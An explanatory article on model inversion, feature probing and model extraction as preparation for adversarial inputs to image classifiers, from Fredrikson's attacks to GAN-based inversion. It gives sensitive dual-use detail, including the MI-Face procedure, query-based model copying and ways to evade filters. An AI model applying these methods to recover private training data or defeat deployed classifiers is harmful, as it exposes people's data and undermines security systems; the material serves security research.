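# Model inversion and feature probing as preparation for adversarial inputs

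## What an attacker needs to know about a model

Model inversion reconstructs an input, or a typical member of a class, from a trained model's outputs, gradients or internal features. Feature probing tests what those internal features encode, usually by training a small classifier on them. Inversion became widely known as a privacy attack after 2015, when Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used a face recogniser's confidence scores to recover likenesses of people in its training data. Probing comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Both can also help an attacker prepare adversarial inputs, because knowing what a model responds to makes it easier to fool.

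An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model err (most researchers say "adversarial example"). Attackers can often produce one without inversion or probing, so the value of either method depends on what an ordinary attack requires and which of those requirements a given attacker cannot meet.

### From pixels to confidence scores

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture), running from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. The list passes through a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the chain as

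F(x) = softmax(Fₙ( … F₂(F₁(x)) … ))

where x is the picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, puts the results through a simple non-linear function and adds an offset. The weights and offsets are the model's parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, the confidence scores, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

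An example with four pixels illustrates the remaining terms. The two pixels in a picture's left column each have brightness 0.6, the two in the right column each have brightness 0.4, and a classifier names the brighter column. Its first layer adds up each column, which gives the pair (1.2, 0.8). These two numbers are the layer's activations for this picture, and the plane on which they can be plotted is the layer's representation space. The last layer multiplies each activation by 5, which gives logits of 6 for "left" and 4 for "right". Softmax turns that gap of 2 into confidences of about 88% and 12%.

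In this plane, movement in one particular direction (first number down, second number up) means "less light on the left, more on the right". A property that a network encodes in this way is a feature. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether each activation is a feature of its own. They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer's space. Both sets looked equally coherent. For instance, the handwritten digits along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. From these visual comparisons, without a quantitative measurement, they concluded that the information is in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

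Some models have no list of classes and instead output a vector called an embedding. Face recognition systems compare two photographs by the distance between their embeddings. If the toy classifier stopped after its first layer, it would place a picture at (1.3, 0.7) close to the original at (1.2, 0.8), and a picture at (0.8, 1.2) farther away.

The last term is the gradient, a list of how strongly an output changes when each input value changes slightly. In the example, the gradient of the gap "right minus left" is +5 for each right-hand pixel and −5 for each left-hand one. Darkening the left pixels by 0.1 and brightening the right ones by 0.1 closes the gap exactly. Anyone who has the parameters can compute the same list for a real network with backpropagation, which is also used in training.

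### What counts as adversarial

The toy picture is now an even grey, and a person could not name the brighter column either, so nobody would call this an attack. The field began with the puzzle that large networks change their answers when people see no change. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich.

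Much of the later literature based its definition on that experiment, using "adversarial example" to mean a small perturbation of a real input that the model had handled correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues for a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The paper sorts attacks by how much freedom the attacker has. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. A looser rule requires only that the content survive. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright filter, since the viewers don't mind. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit any input and doesn't have to preserve a starting one.

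Inputs that an attacker builds from scratch can defeat protections against small changes to existing inputs. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained an image generator on handwritten digits and searched it for digits that a classifier misread. One of the classifiers they targeted had a mathematical certificate that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 5.8% of digits. Human raters recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images, all of which the classifier misread. Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the certificate, which covers only perturbations of existing images.

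When an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat, the correct label is still "cat", and no one needs to check. An input made from scratch has no original label, so raters have to judge what it shows before anyone can say the model is wrong. Song and colleagues restrict their definition to pictures that look legitimate to people. This excludes a pattern in which a person sees nothing but which a model confidently calls a cat, though the wider definition of Gilmer and colleagues includes it.

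### The objective and its bounds

For perturbations, the attacker's problem has a standard form. Given a picture x and a target class t, find the change δ that solves

maximise Fₜ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where Fₜ is the confidence score of the target class, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the budget. The altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a chosen one, maximises the model's loss on the true class instead, the quantity that training tries to make small. This is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, fixing the wrong answer and looking for the smallest δ that produced it.

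The size of a change can be measured in several ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. Changing all four toy pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.2, whereas changing one pixel by 0.2 gives 0.2 on both. When a change is spread over every value, the gap between the two measures grows with the size of the picture. A colour picture 200 pixels on a side has 120,000 values. Shifting each by 0.0033, less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, gives an L2 size of about 1.1, slightly more than changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum. Carlini and Wagner, who attack under both bounds, decline to say which is better, because neither matches human perception exactly.

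*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes to the input can be enough. If a score depends on n input values with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε × m × n. In the toy case that is 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2. With 120,000 values, the weights can be a thousand times smaller and a shift of 0.0033 still moves the score by about 2. The paper's one-step attack uses the same method, but with the sign of the gradient instead of the weights. On a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25, a change that leaves the digits readable. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, an ε of 0.007 changed the label of the paper's example picture.

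All of this depends on knowing which direction to change the input. Random noise raises some scores and lowers others, and these effects cancel on average. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits. With noise so strong that people could hardly read the images, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

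Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that repeats the gradient step many times, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. If they are right, an attacker who has the model and wants to alter one given picture would gain little from studying the model further.

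### What each level of access leaves out

Few attackers are in that position. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the parameters. It reserves "white-box" for an attacker who has all four. The term is commonly used more loosely for any attacker who has the parameters, and with them the gradients. The difference matters because model weights often circulate without their training data. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as an intermediate, "gray-box" case in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

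The missing data hardly matters for an attack on a single image, but it does for an attack like the one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which uses one faint pattern to make a network misclassify most images it is added to. The method optimises the pattern over a sample of realistic images, which an attacker with only the weights doesn't have. White-box access also doesn't show which layer to attack. An attacker who wants to disturb a network's intermediate activations rather than its final scores can read every value in every layer, but the values are unlabelled, and probes can label only some of them.

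With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and see the answers. The attacker cannot run backpropagation through the model to find a useful direction in which to change an input, but can find one through queries. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores shift between neighbouring inputs. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is practical in many settings, though the defender could notice them.

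The alternative is a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target to prepare the attack. In the strict version that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the input. The attack then depends on transfer, the success of an adversarial input on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer does occur, but its success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits across six small classifiers, and the digits caused error rates from 2% to 87% on models other than their source. More than a decade later, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still describes the lack of any guarantee of success as an important weakness of these attacks. The networks that Mądry and colleagues hardened against attack give a rough idea of how much direct access helps. Their classifier for small colour photographs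 kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

A surrogate also needs training data, and getting it is often the harder problem. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with no large dataset who could see only the labels that a remote classifier returned. They first trained the surrogate on random noise, and it failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was made for. The surrogate did learn from a small set of realistic examples, such as ten images of each digit, which they expanded with synthetic variants and had the target label. Adversarial inputs made on this surrogate fooled the remote classifier 84% of the time. Even then, the attacker cannot see which of the surrogate's internal features the target shares,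 so there is no sure way to choose a layer where an attack will transfer.

### What reconnaissance can supply

Filling such gaps in advance is called reconnaissance, which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines as gathering information about a system in order to plan later operations. One attack can serve as reconnaissance for another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives the example of model extraction, the copying of a model through queries, which can enable both inversion and adversarial inputs. Inversion and probing can also prepare for later attacks, and they yield three kinds of information.

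The most direct use of inversion is to produce stand-in data. If inversion produces images that the target model treats as typical of its classes, the attacker can train a surrogate on them, or compute a universal pattern from them, without seeing a real training image. The failure with random noise shows that not every synthetic input works. The images have to resemble real data in the ways the later attack relies on, which may not be the ways that make a picture look good to a person.

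Probing mostly yields directions in representation space, which are vectors along which a layer's activations change from one class to another, or from "no glasses" to "glasses". An attacker can then try to shift the activations along such a vector. This helps least when the attacker already has the target model's gradient and a single image to alter, because projected gradient descent seems to leave little room for improvement there. It is more promising for attacks that must transfer from a surrogate model to the target, because a direction that many models share may carry over when a quirk of the surrogate's final scores would not.

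Sometimes an attacker can use the reconstruction from model inversion as an input without further work. For example, a successful search for an image that a model confidently assigns to one person produces an image that the attacker can submit to that model. Whether this amounts to an attack depends on how much freedom the attacker has in choosing the input, as Gilmer and colleagues describe. The image can look like anything if a login system accepts any uploaded file, but not if a guard is watching the camera.

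## The model inversion attack of Fredrikson and colleagues

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced the term "model inversion" and the basic method in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), where they attacked a formula for dosing a blood thinner to recover genetic information. Accounts of the subject often begin a year later, with an attack that recovered faces. Packt's *Understanding model inversion attacks*, part of a 2024 book on adversarial AI, for example, starts with "the first model inversion attack in 2015".

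The correct date matters because inferring genes and reconstructing faces require different attacks. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) distinguish the two in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows most of a person's record and infers one missing value. In typical instance reconstruction, the attacker starts with only the name of a class and produces an example of it, such as a face. Typical instance reconstruction is more useful to someone who wants to fool a model, but it developed from attribute inference.

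### Filling in a missing gene

The warfarin doses that patients need can differ by a factor of ten. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. An international consortium therefore fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum that predicts a patient's dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and the variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers often publish such formulas while keeping the patient records private. Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether someone with the formula could infer a patient's variants of the two genes from the patient's dose.

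Their attacker knows the dose on which the patient settled and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each value of each attribute is among the patients, and how large the formula's errors tend to be, both of which often appear in print. VKORC1 comes in three combinations. The attacker inserts each one into the patient's record, runs the formula and computes

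score(v) = err(y, f(v, x₂, …, x_d)) × p₁(v) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

Here v is the candidate value, y is the real dose and f is the formula. err gives the probability of the difference between y and the dose that f predicts, and each p is the frequency of a value among the patients. If other attributes are missing too, the attacker tries all their combinations and adds up the scores for each v. The attacker then guesses the v with the highest total.

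In an invented example of how the two kinds of evidence interact, suppose the formula predicts 20, 30 and 40 mg a week for the three combinations, its typical error is 10 mg, and the patient takes 38 mg. On a bell curve, the relative likelihoods of the three errors are 0.20, 0.73 and 0.98, so the third combination fits best. But if 40% of patients have the first combination, 40% the second and 20% the third, multiplying the likelihoods by these shares gives scores of 0.08, 0.29 and 0.20, and the attacker guesses the second.

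Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no other rule makes fewer wrong guesses on average, provided the attacker knows only these frequencies and treats the attributes as independent. Real attributes are often correlated, which weakens the guarantee. The attack fails against any model whose output depends little on the hidden attribute.

In the warfarin study, the attack guessed VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, against 36% for always naming the most common combination. A regression that the researchers fitted directly to the patient records to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the direct regression beat the 75% accuracy of always naming the most common variant. The attack was also about three points more accurate on VKORC1 for the 2,644 patients whose data were used to fit the dosing formula than for 853 others. It therefore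 relied mostly on a general link between gene and dose, but the formula also leaked a little about the patients used to fit it.

### Survey answers from decision trees

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart first tried the old estimator on decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a record, and the answers determine the path to a prediction. Users of BigML, an online machine learning service, had published trees built on two surveys. One survey, with 332 usable responses, covered steak preferences and risk-taking, and asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other, with 16,127, covered marital happiness and asked whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the answer to the embarrassing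 question.

The old estimator gave too many false positives. On the marriage survey, about 60% of the people it identified as viewers had answered "no". The researchers then noticed that BigML's downloadable trees also listed how many training records had followed each path. Those counts give information about which answers occur together, which the 2014 method lacked. The new estimator weights each path that fits the respondent's known answers by its share of the training records, and combines this with the overall frequency of "yes" and "no".

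In the table, precision is the share of "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the attack found.

| Survey | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | With path counts | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% |
| Steak | 2014 estimator | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Steak | Always "no" | 82.9% | – | 0% |
| Marriage | With path counts | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
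| Marriage | 2014 estimator | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Marriage | Always "no" | 82.0% | – | 0% |

The attack's perfect precision is based on few people. It found 12 of the approximately 57 steak survey respondents who had admitted to cheating. On the marriage survey, it found roughly 20 people out of some 2,900. The accuracy figures for that survey are also inconsistent, because an attack with no false alarms cannot be less accurate than always guessing "no" for the same people. Mehnaz and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure here because, where 80% of people share an answer, guessing it every time gives 80% accuracy without using the model.

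The leak depended on who was in the training data. When Fredrikson and colleagues built new decision trees on half of each survey, the attack's precision was up to 70 points higher for people in that half than for people in the other half.

### MI-Face, line by line

Trying every value works for a gene with three combinations or a yes-or-no question. A face image of 92 by 112 pixels has 10,304 values, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can try them all. The 2015 paper's other attack, MI-Face, searches with the gradient instead. The attacker chooses a person, whom the recogniser knows as class t, and proceeds as follows:

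1. Define the cost of an image x as c(x) = 1 − fₜ(x) + AuxTerm(x), where fₜ(x) is the model's confidence that x shows the target.
2. Start from a black image, x₀ = 0.
3. Up to α = 5,000 times, compute xᵢ = Process(xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇c(xᵢ₋₁)), with step size λ = 0.1.
4. Stop if the new cost is at least as high as the highest of the previous β = 100 costs.
5. Stop if the new cost is at most γ = 0.99.
6. Return the image with the lowest cost.

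AuxTerm lets the attacker add side information, such as a blurred photograph of the target. If the attacker has only a name, AuxTerm is zero and the cost is one minus the confidence. Each pass uses the gradient of the cost, ∇c, to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the target's score. Adversarial perturbations use the same calculation, but they start from a photograph and limit the total change.

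Process is an optional clean-up after each step. The researchers used it only on their most complex network, whose first layers compress an image and can restore it. They searched among the compressed versions, and at every step they restored the image, removed noise, sharpened it and compressed it again. This made the faces noticeably clearer.

The stopping rule in step 5 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A cost of 0.99 means a confidence of 1%, but a model that favoured none of 40 people would already give each of them 2.5%. The search would usually end after a single step, yet some runs took thousands. The accompanying text gives the opposite rule, ending descent when the cost is at least γ, which would stop unsuccessful runs but not successful ones. The intended rule was most likely to stop once the confidence, not the cost, reached 0.99. The documentation of a widely used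 reimplementation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *Model Inversion*, keeps the value and labels it only "threshold for descent stopping criterion".

### The face test

Fredrikson and colleagues ran MI-Face on a public set of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people. They trained three recognisers on seven photographs per person and kept the other three for checking. The simplest recogniser, softmax regression, computes each person's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The second has a hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the scores, and the third is the network with compressing layers.

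| Model | Recognition error | Average steps | Time per face | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | Sharp features |
| One hidden layer | 4.2% | about 3,100 | about 21 minutes | Faint outline |
| Compressing layers | 3.3% | about 4,700 | about 11 minutes | Blurry |

To test whether people could recognise the reconstructions, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was absent. The target appeared in 80% of the line-ups. For softmax regression, workers gave the correct answer 75% of the time overall and identified the target 87% of the time when it was present. Workers with a good record on the task reached nearly 95%. Accuracy was lower for the other two models, but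 still at least twice that of random guessing, which would be right about one time in six.

So the least accurate recogniser gave away the clearest faces. Its gradient suggests why. For softmax regression with weights wₖ for person k,

∇fₜ = fₜ × (wₜ − Σₖ fₖwₖ)

The sum averages everyone's weights in proportion to the model's current confidence in each person. Every step therefore adds to the image a picture of how the target's weights differ from that average. Each person's weights have the same layout as a photograph, and training makes them bright where that person's photographs tend to be brighter than other people's. If the model has hidden layers between the pixels and the scores, no single picture of this kind exists.

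Accuracy does not make a model safe from inversion. Mehnaz and colleagues point to a later proof that ties a model's predictive power to this kind of reconstruction, because both depend on a strong link between features and labels. They regard the leak as a property of good classifiers, since an attacker can recover the typical traits of a class from a model that has not memorised any photograph. Those traits are more useful than one person's actual photograph to an attacker preparing adversarial inputs.

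### Working through queries

All these runs used white-box access. An attacker limited to queries has to estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down and comparing the scores, which takes 2 × 10,304 queries per step. At the 70 milliseconds per query that Fredrikson and colleagues assumed, one step takes 24 minutes. They estimated that a run on either of the two larger networks, which needs 3,100 to 4,700 steps, would take roughly 50 to 80 days. Softmax regression needs only a few steps, and the query version of that attack produced faces that looked identical to the white-box ones.

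Because the attack compares scores, rounding them suggests itself as a defence. A small change to one pixel barely changes the confidence, so the service will often return the same rounded score twice, and the estimated gradient is then zero. The researchers rounded the softmax model's scores to multiples of r. At r = 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at r = 0.1 it produced no image at all. Rounding makes little difference to a user who only wants to know whether a match is strong.

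This tested only one attack on the simplest of the three models. Rounding does nothing against someone who has the parameters, and Fredrikson and colleagues had not tried attacks adapted to it. An attacker could, for instance, change many pixels at once so that the score moves by more than the rounding step. For decision trees, they found that the order of the questions mattered. When they put the sensitive question first in the steak tree, inversion did only 1% better than guessing, and the tree's accuracy was at its highest. Later defences change how the model is trained or what it returns, and usually reduce its accuracy somewhat.

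Copying the model first makes the query bill smaller. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, treat each answer as an equation in the unknown parameters. A two-class logistic regression reports

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Applying the inverse of the outer function to a query's output gives the value of w·x + β, so each query yields a linear equation in the weights w and the offset β. With d input values there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine the model exactly. On the datasets tested, this took 41 queries on average.

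They then copied the softmax face recogniser of 2015, which has 412,160 unknown parameters. The equations did not determine it fully, but after 41,216 queries the copy's confidences differed from the original's by only about 0.001. White-box inversion of the copy produced faces that they could not distinguish from those recovered from the original. Recovering all 40 faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries and 16 hours, compared with 10 hours for the copy. Copying helps only with several targets, because by their count recovering a single face directly takes about 20,600 queries. But that count covers only one gradient estimate, and the 2015 runs averaged 5.6 steps, so the true saving may have been larger.

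With a copy of the model, the attacker also doesn't need to choose each query based on the last answer. They can send one batch of queries and do the rest offline, where the service cannot observe it. *PrivacyRaven* (2021), a privacy testing tool from Trail of Bits, likewise extracts a substitute model before inverting it. *From Head to Tail* (Li et al., 2025) used a surrogate model to find good starting points for a black-box search, and needed about 5% as many queries as the best earlier attacks.

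Hiding the confidence scores altogether does not prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted several kinds of model from class labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time, but extraction took up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence scores. They describe extraction as a possible "stepping stone to evasion", meaning the use of adversarial inputs to get past a spam or malware filter. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, doubts that thousands of probes would go unnoticed in a protected network, but adds that a copy with 90% accuracy may be enough for an attacker and may take far fewer probes.

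### From a reconstruction to an attack

An example with two pixels shows how inversion can supply the direction for an adversarial change. Let a model's confidence in class A be

f(a, b) = sigmoid(2a − b)

where a and b are brightness values between 0 and 1 and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Class B receives the remaining confidence. The black image (0, 0) scores 0.5. The gradient there is (0.5, −0.25), so the first step of MI-Face goes to (0.05, −0.025), and Process, which here keeps pixels within their range, resets b to 0. Pixel a continues to rise while b stays where it is. The search ends at (1, 0), with a confidence of 0.88.

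The attacker learns from this image that brightness in pixel a counts towards class A. The image doesn't show whether brightness in b counts against it, because a pixel with no influence would also have stayed at 0. In a second run from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), b falls to 0, so its weight is negative. The attacker still doesn't know the sizes of the weights, but the signs are enough to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

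A different picture, (0.2, 0.6), has a score of sigmoid(−0.2) = 0.45, so the model classifies it as B. The attacker brightens a by 0.1 and darkens b by 0.1, which gives (0.3, 0.5). The score rises to sigmoid(0.1) = 0.525, and the model now classifies the picture as A. This is the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with the signs taken from the reconstruction. Of the four ways to shift both pixels by 0.1, only this one changes the classification.

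The method works because 2a − b has the same slope everywhere. What the attacker learned at (1, 0) also holds at (0.2, 0.6) and for every other picture, so one inversion can serve any number of attacks. Deep networks don't have this property. Suppose instead that class A means "both pixels bright or both dark", with a confidence of

g(a, b) = sigmoid((2a − 1)(2b − 1))

Inversion from (0.6, 0.6) ends at (1, 1), with a score of 0.73, which suggests that brightness in both pixels counts towards A. Inversion from (0.4, 0.4) would have ended at (0, 0), an equally good example of class A that would suggest the opposite. Brightening both pixels of (0.2, 0.6) by 0.1 lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.46. Pixel a is dark in that picture, so b has to be darkened to make the pixels agree.

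A deep network has many such interactions, and its gradient at a reconstructed face may be of little use for predicting its gradient at someone else's photograph. Plain gradient search on a deep network also tends to produce patterns that score highly without resembling the class. Later attacks therefore confine the search with an image generator, but Ho, Koh and colleagues (2026) still found high-scoring reconstructions that did not look like the person. To use inversion against deep networks, an attacker has to extract something from it that carries over from one input to another.

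Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart saw the connection to adversarial inputs but did not pursue it. In discussing related work, they describe evasion attacks on spam filters and virus scanners and distinguish them from their own work on privacy. They add that a link between the two would be interesting to explore, since "the mechanisms used for our attacks might prove useful in their settings".

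## Inverting deep networks

When run on a deep network, MI-Face's pixel search finds images that score highly but show no face. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three deep face recognisers trained on 1,000 celebrities. The recognisers assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but human viewers saw only meaningless patterns. The researchers checked the images with a separate recogniser that was 96% accurate on the same celebrities. The attack accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that such a separate recogniser assigns to the right person, was 0% for all three networks.

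A 64-by-64-pixel colour image, the size used in that test, has 12,288 values, and almost every combination of them is noise. Training adjusts a network's scores only on photographs, so nothing keeps the scores low on other images. This mattered little for the 2015 softmax recogniser, whose gradients looked like faces. In a deep network, the gradient changes with every step, and the search stops at the first pattern where no small change raises the score. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in ordinarily trained models this gradient often points far from any change that would turn one realistic image into another.

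The search therefore needs outside information about what images look like. Researchers have supplied it with a smoothness penalty, a second network trained on photographs, and an image generator.

### Matching a layer's activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know what each layer of a network retains about a photograph. They recorded a layer's activations for the photograph, Φ₀, and then searched from random noise for an image x with the same activations:

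minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a Σ |xᵢⱼ|⁶ + b Σ ((xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²)^(β/2)

The first term measures the mismatch between the two sets of activations. The second keeps brightness values in range, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The third term's exponent β sets how heavily it penalises large differences relative to small ones. Suppose brightness rises by 1 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so the search can concentrate changes at isolated pixels, and it produced spikes. With β = 2, the single jump still has a penalty of 1, but the ten steps have a total penalty of only 0.1. This removes the spikes but also softens edges.

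Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this to 100 photographs and a close copy of AlexNet. In the table, the mismatch is a percentage of the typical distance between two photographs' activations. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one patch of the image, while a unit in a fully connected layer responds to the whole image.

| Layer | Mismatch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Nearly the original photograph |
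| Last convolutional | 25.7% | Faithful but fuzzy |
| First fully connected | 18.6% | Similar parts, differently arranged |
| Last (logits) | 8.5% | A few recognisable parts, some repeated at several places and sizes |

Inverting the last layer produces the least faithful image, even though the mismatch is lowest there. Mismatch measures only the differences between images that change the layer's output, and few differences change the output of the last layer. When the smoothness penalty was a hundredth as strong, the last layer's mismatch fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

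Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder, a second network f that turns activations back into images. They trained it on photographs and their activations to minimise the average of

‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

The best answer to this task is the average of all photographs that would have produced the given activations. If a layer encodes that there is a ball but not whether it is on the left or the right, the decoder outputs two faint balls. Blur therefore shows what information the layer has dropped, but it also limits the method. In a follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox describe their earlier results as over-smoothed because of this averaging.

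A trained decoder needs about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search. It also needs only the target's activations for training, not its gradients.

For the deepest layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions lose the colours and positions of objects, while the decoder recovers the colours and rough positions even from the logits. Both results can be correct. The search can return any sufficiently smooth image with matching activations, including one in the wrong colours. The decoder averages only over photographs, and among photographs the logits apparently narrow down the colour well. A search that fails to recover a property therefore doesn't prove that the layer has discarded it.

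To test where the colour came from, Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. The reconstructions from the logits changed colour to match, so the logits contained the colour information. Most of the information was in the small logits, since reconstructions stayed good without the five largest and depended much more on the rest. A service that returns scores for every class therefore reveals more about the input than one that returns only the top five. Rounding the scores would erase many of the small values.

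Other colours came from the decoder itself. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures, the decoder still produced green grass and blue sky. It had learned these colours from its training photographs, and it sometimes produced the wrong ones.

The strength of penalties needs tuning for each network and, in Mahendran and Vedaldi's work, for groups of layers. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) instead use a fixed set of random image transformations. They inverted a wide range of classifiers with the same settings, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another.

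### Images that a layer treats alike

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why there are so many solutions. Its first layer gives (1.2, 0.8) for the original picture, in which each column is evenly bright. A picture with 0.9 and 0.3 on the left and 0.1 and 0.7 on the right has the same column sums, so it gives the same pair. Inverting (1.2, 0.8) can return either picture or any of infinitely many others. A light smoothness penalty selects the even picture, but the evenness comes from the penalty rather than from the activations. If the original had been the uneven picture, the reconstruction would be wrong even though its activations matched.

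Inversion returns one of a set of inputs that produce similar activations at a layer. Comparing several reconstructions from the same activations shows which properties of the input the layer preserves, because those stay the same across reconstructions while the others vary. For example, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the activations from one photograph of a flamingo and obtained images with several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places.

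Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, made much sharper reconstructions from logits. Their decoder receives random numbers along with the logits, so it can produce different images from the same logits. A second network scores each image on whether it looks real and fits the logits. The reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but lost mirror orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. For example, a reconstructed group of dogs could contain more or fewer dogs than the original. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position were lost because the classifiers had been trained on mirrored and shifted copies of their images.

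They also compared an ordinary network with one of the same design that had been hardened against adversarial inputs. Four raters strongly preferred the hardened network's reconstructions, judging them closer to the originals. Hardening may therefore make a model's outputs more revealing.

An attacker can use knowledge of both what a network's layers keep and what they discard. If a copyright filter's layers discard mirror orientation, someone trying to get a pirated film past it gains nothing by mirroring the picture and has to change something the layers keep. An attacker who wants a very different-looking image to receive the same label can vary anything the layers discard.

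An image property that can be recovered from a layer doesn't necessarily affect the classification. For example, the background may be recoverable from the logits even if replacing it would never change the winning class. Also, a layer that is unaffected by ordinary variation can still respond to unnatural patterns. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that adversarial changes consist of fine, structured noise that hardly ever occurs in natural images. Their smoothness penalty suppresses such noise, so it wouldn't appear in the reconstructions.

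### Searching through a generator

Feature inversion starts from the activations of a particular image. An attacker who has only a class name needs class inversion, the task that MI-Face attempted, and the most successful approach uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D tries to tell the generated images from real ones. Training improves each against the other until the generator draws realistic images. Zhang and colleagues trained one on public faces and then searched over z instead of pixels:

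minimise −D(G(z)) − 100 log T_c(G(z))

Here T_c is the target model's confidence in class c. The first term penalises images that the discriminator scores as unrealistic, and the second rewards a high score for the intended person. Each attack made five attempts of 1,500 steps and kept the one with the highest confidence. While training the generator, the researchers also rewarded it for images that produced different activations in the target, since otherwise the target's outputs could not have distinguished the candidates.

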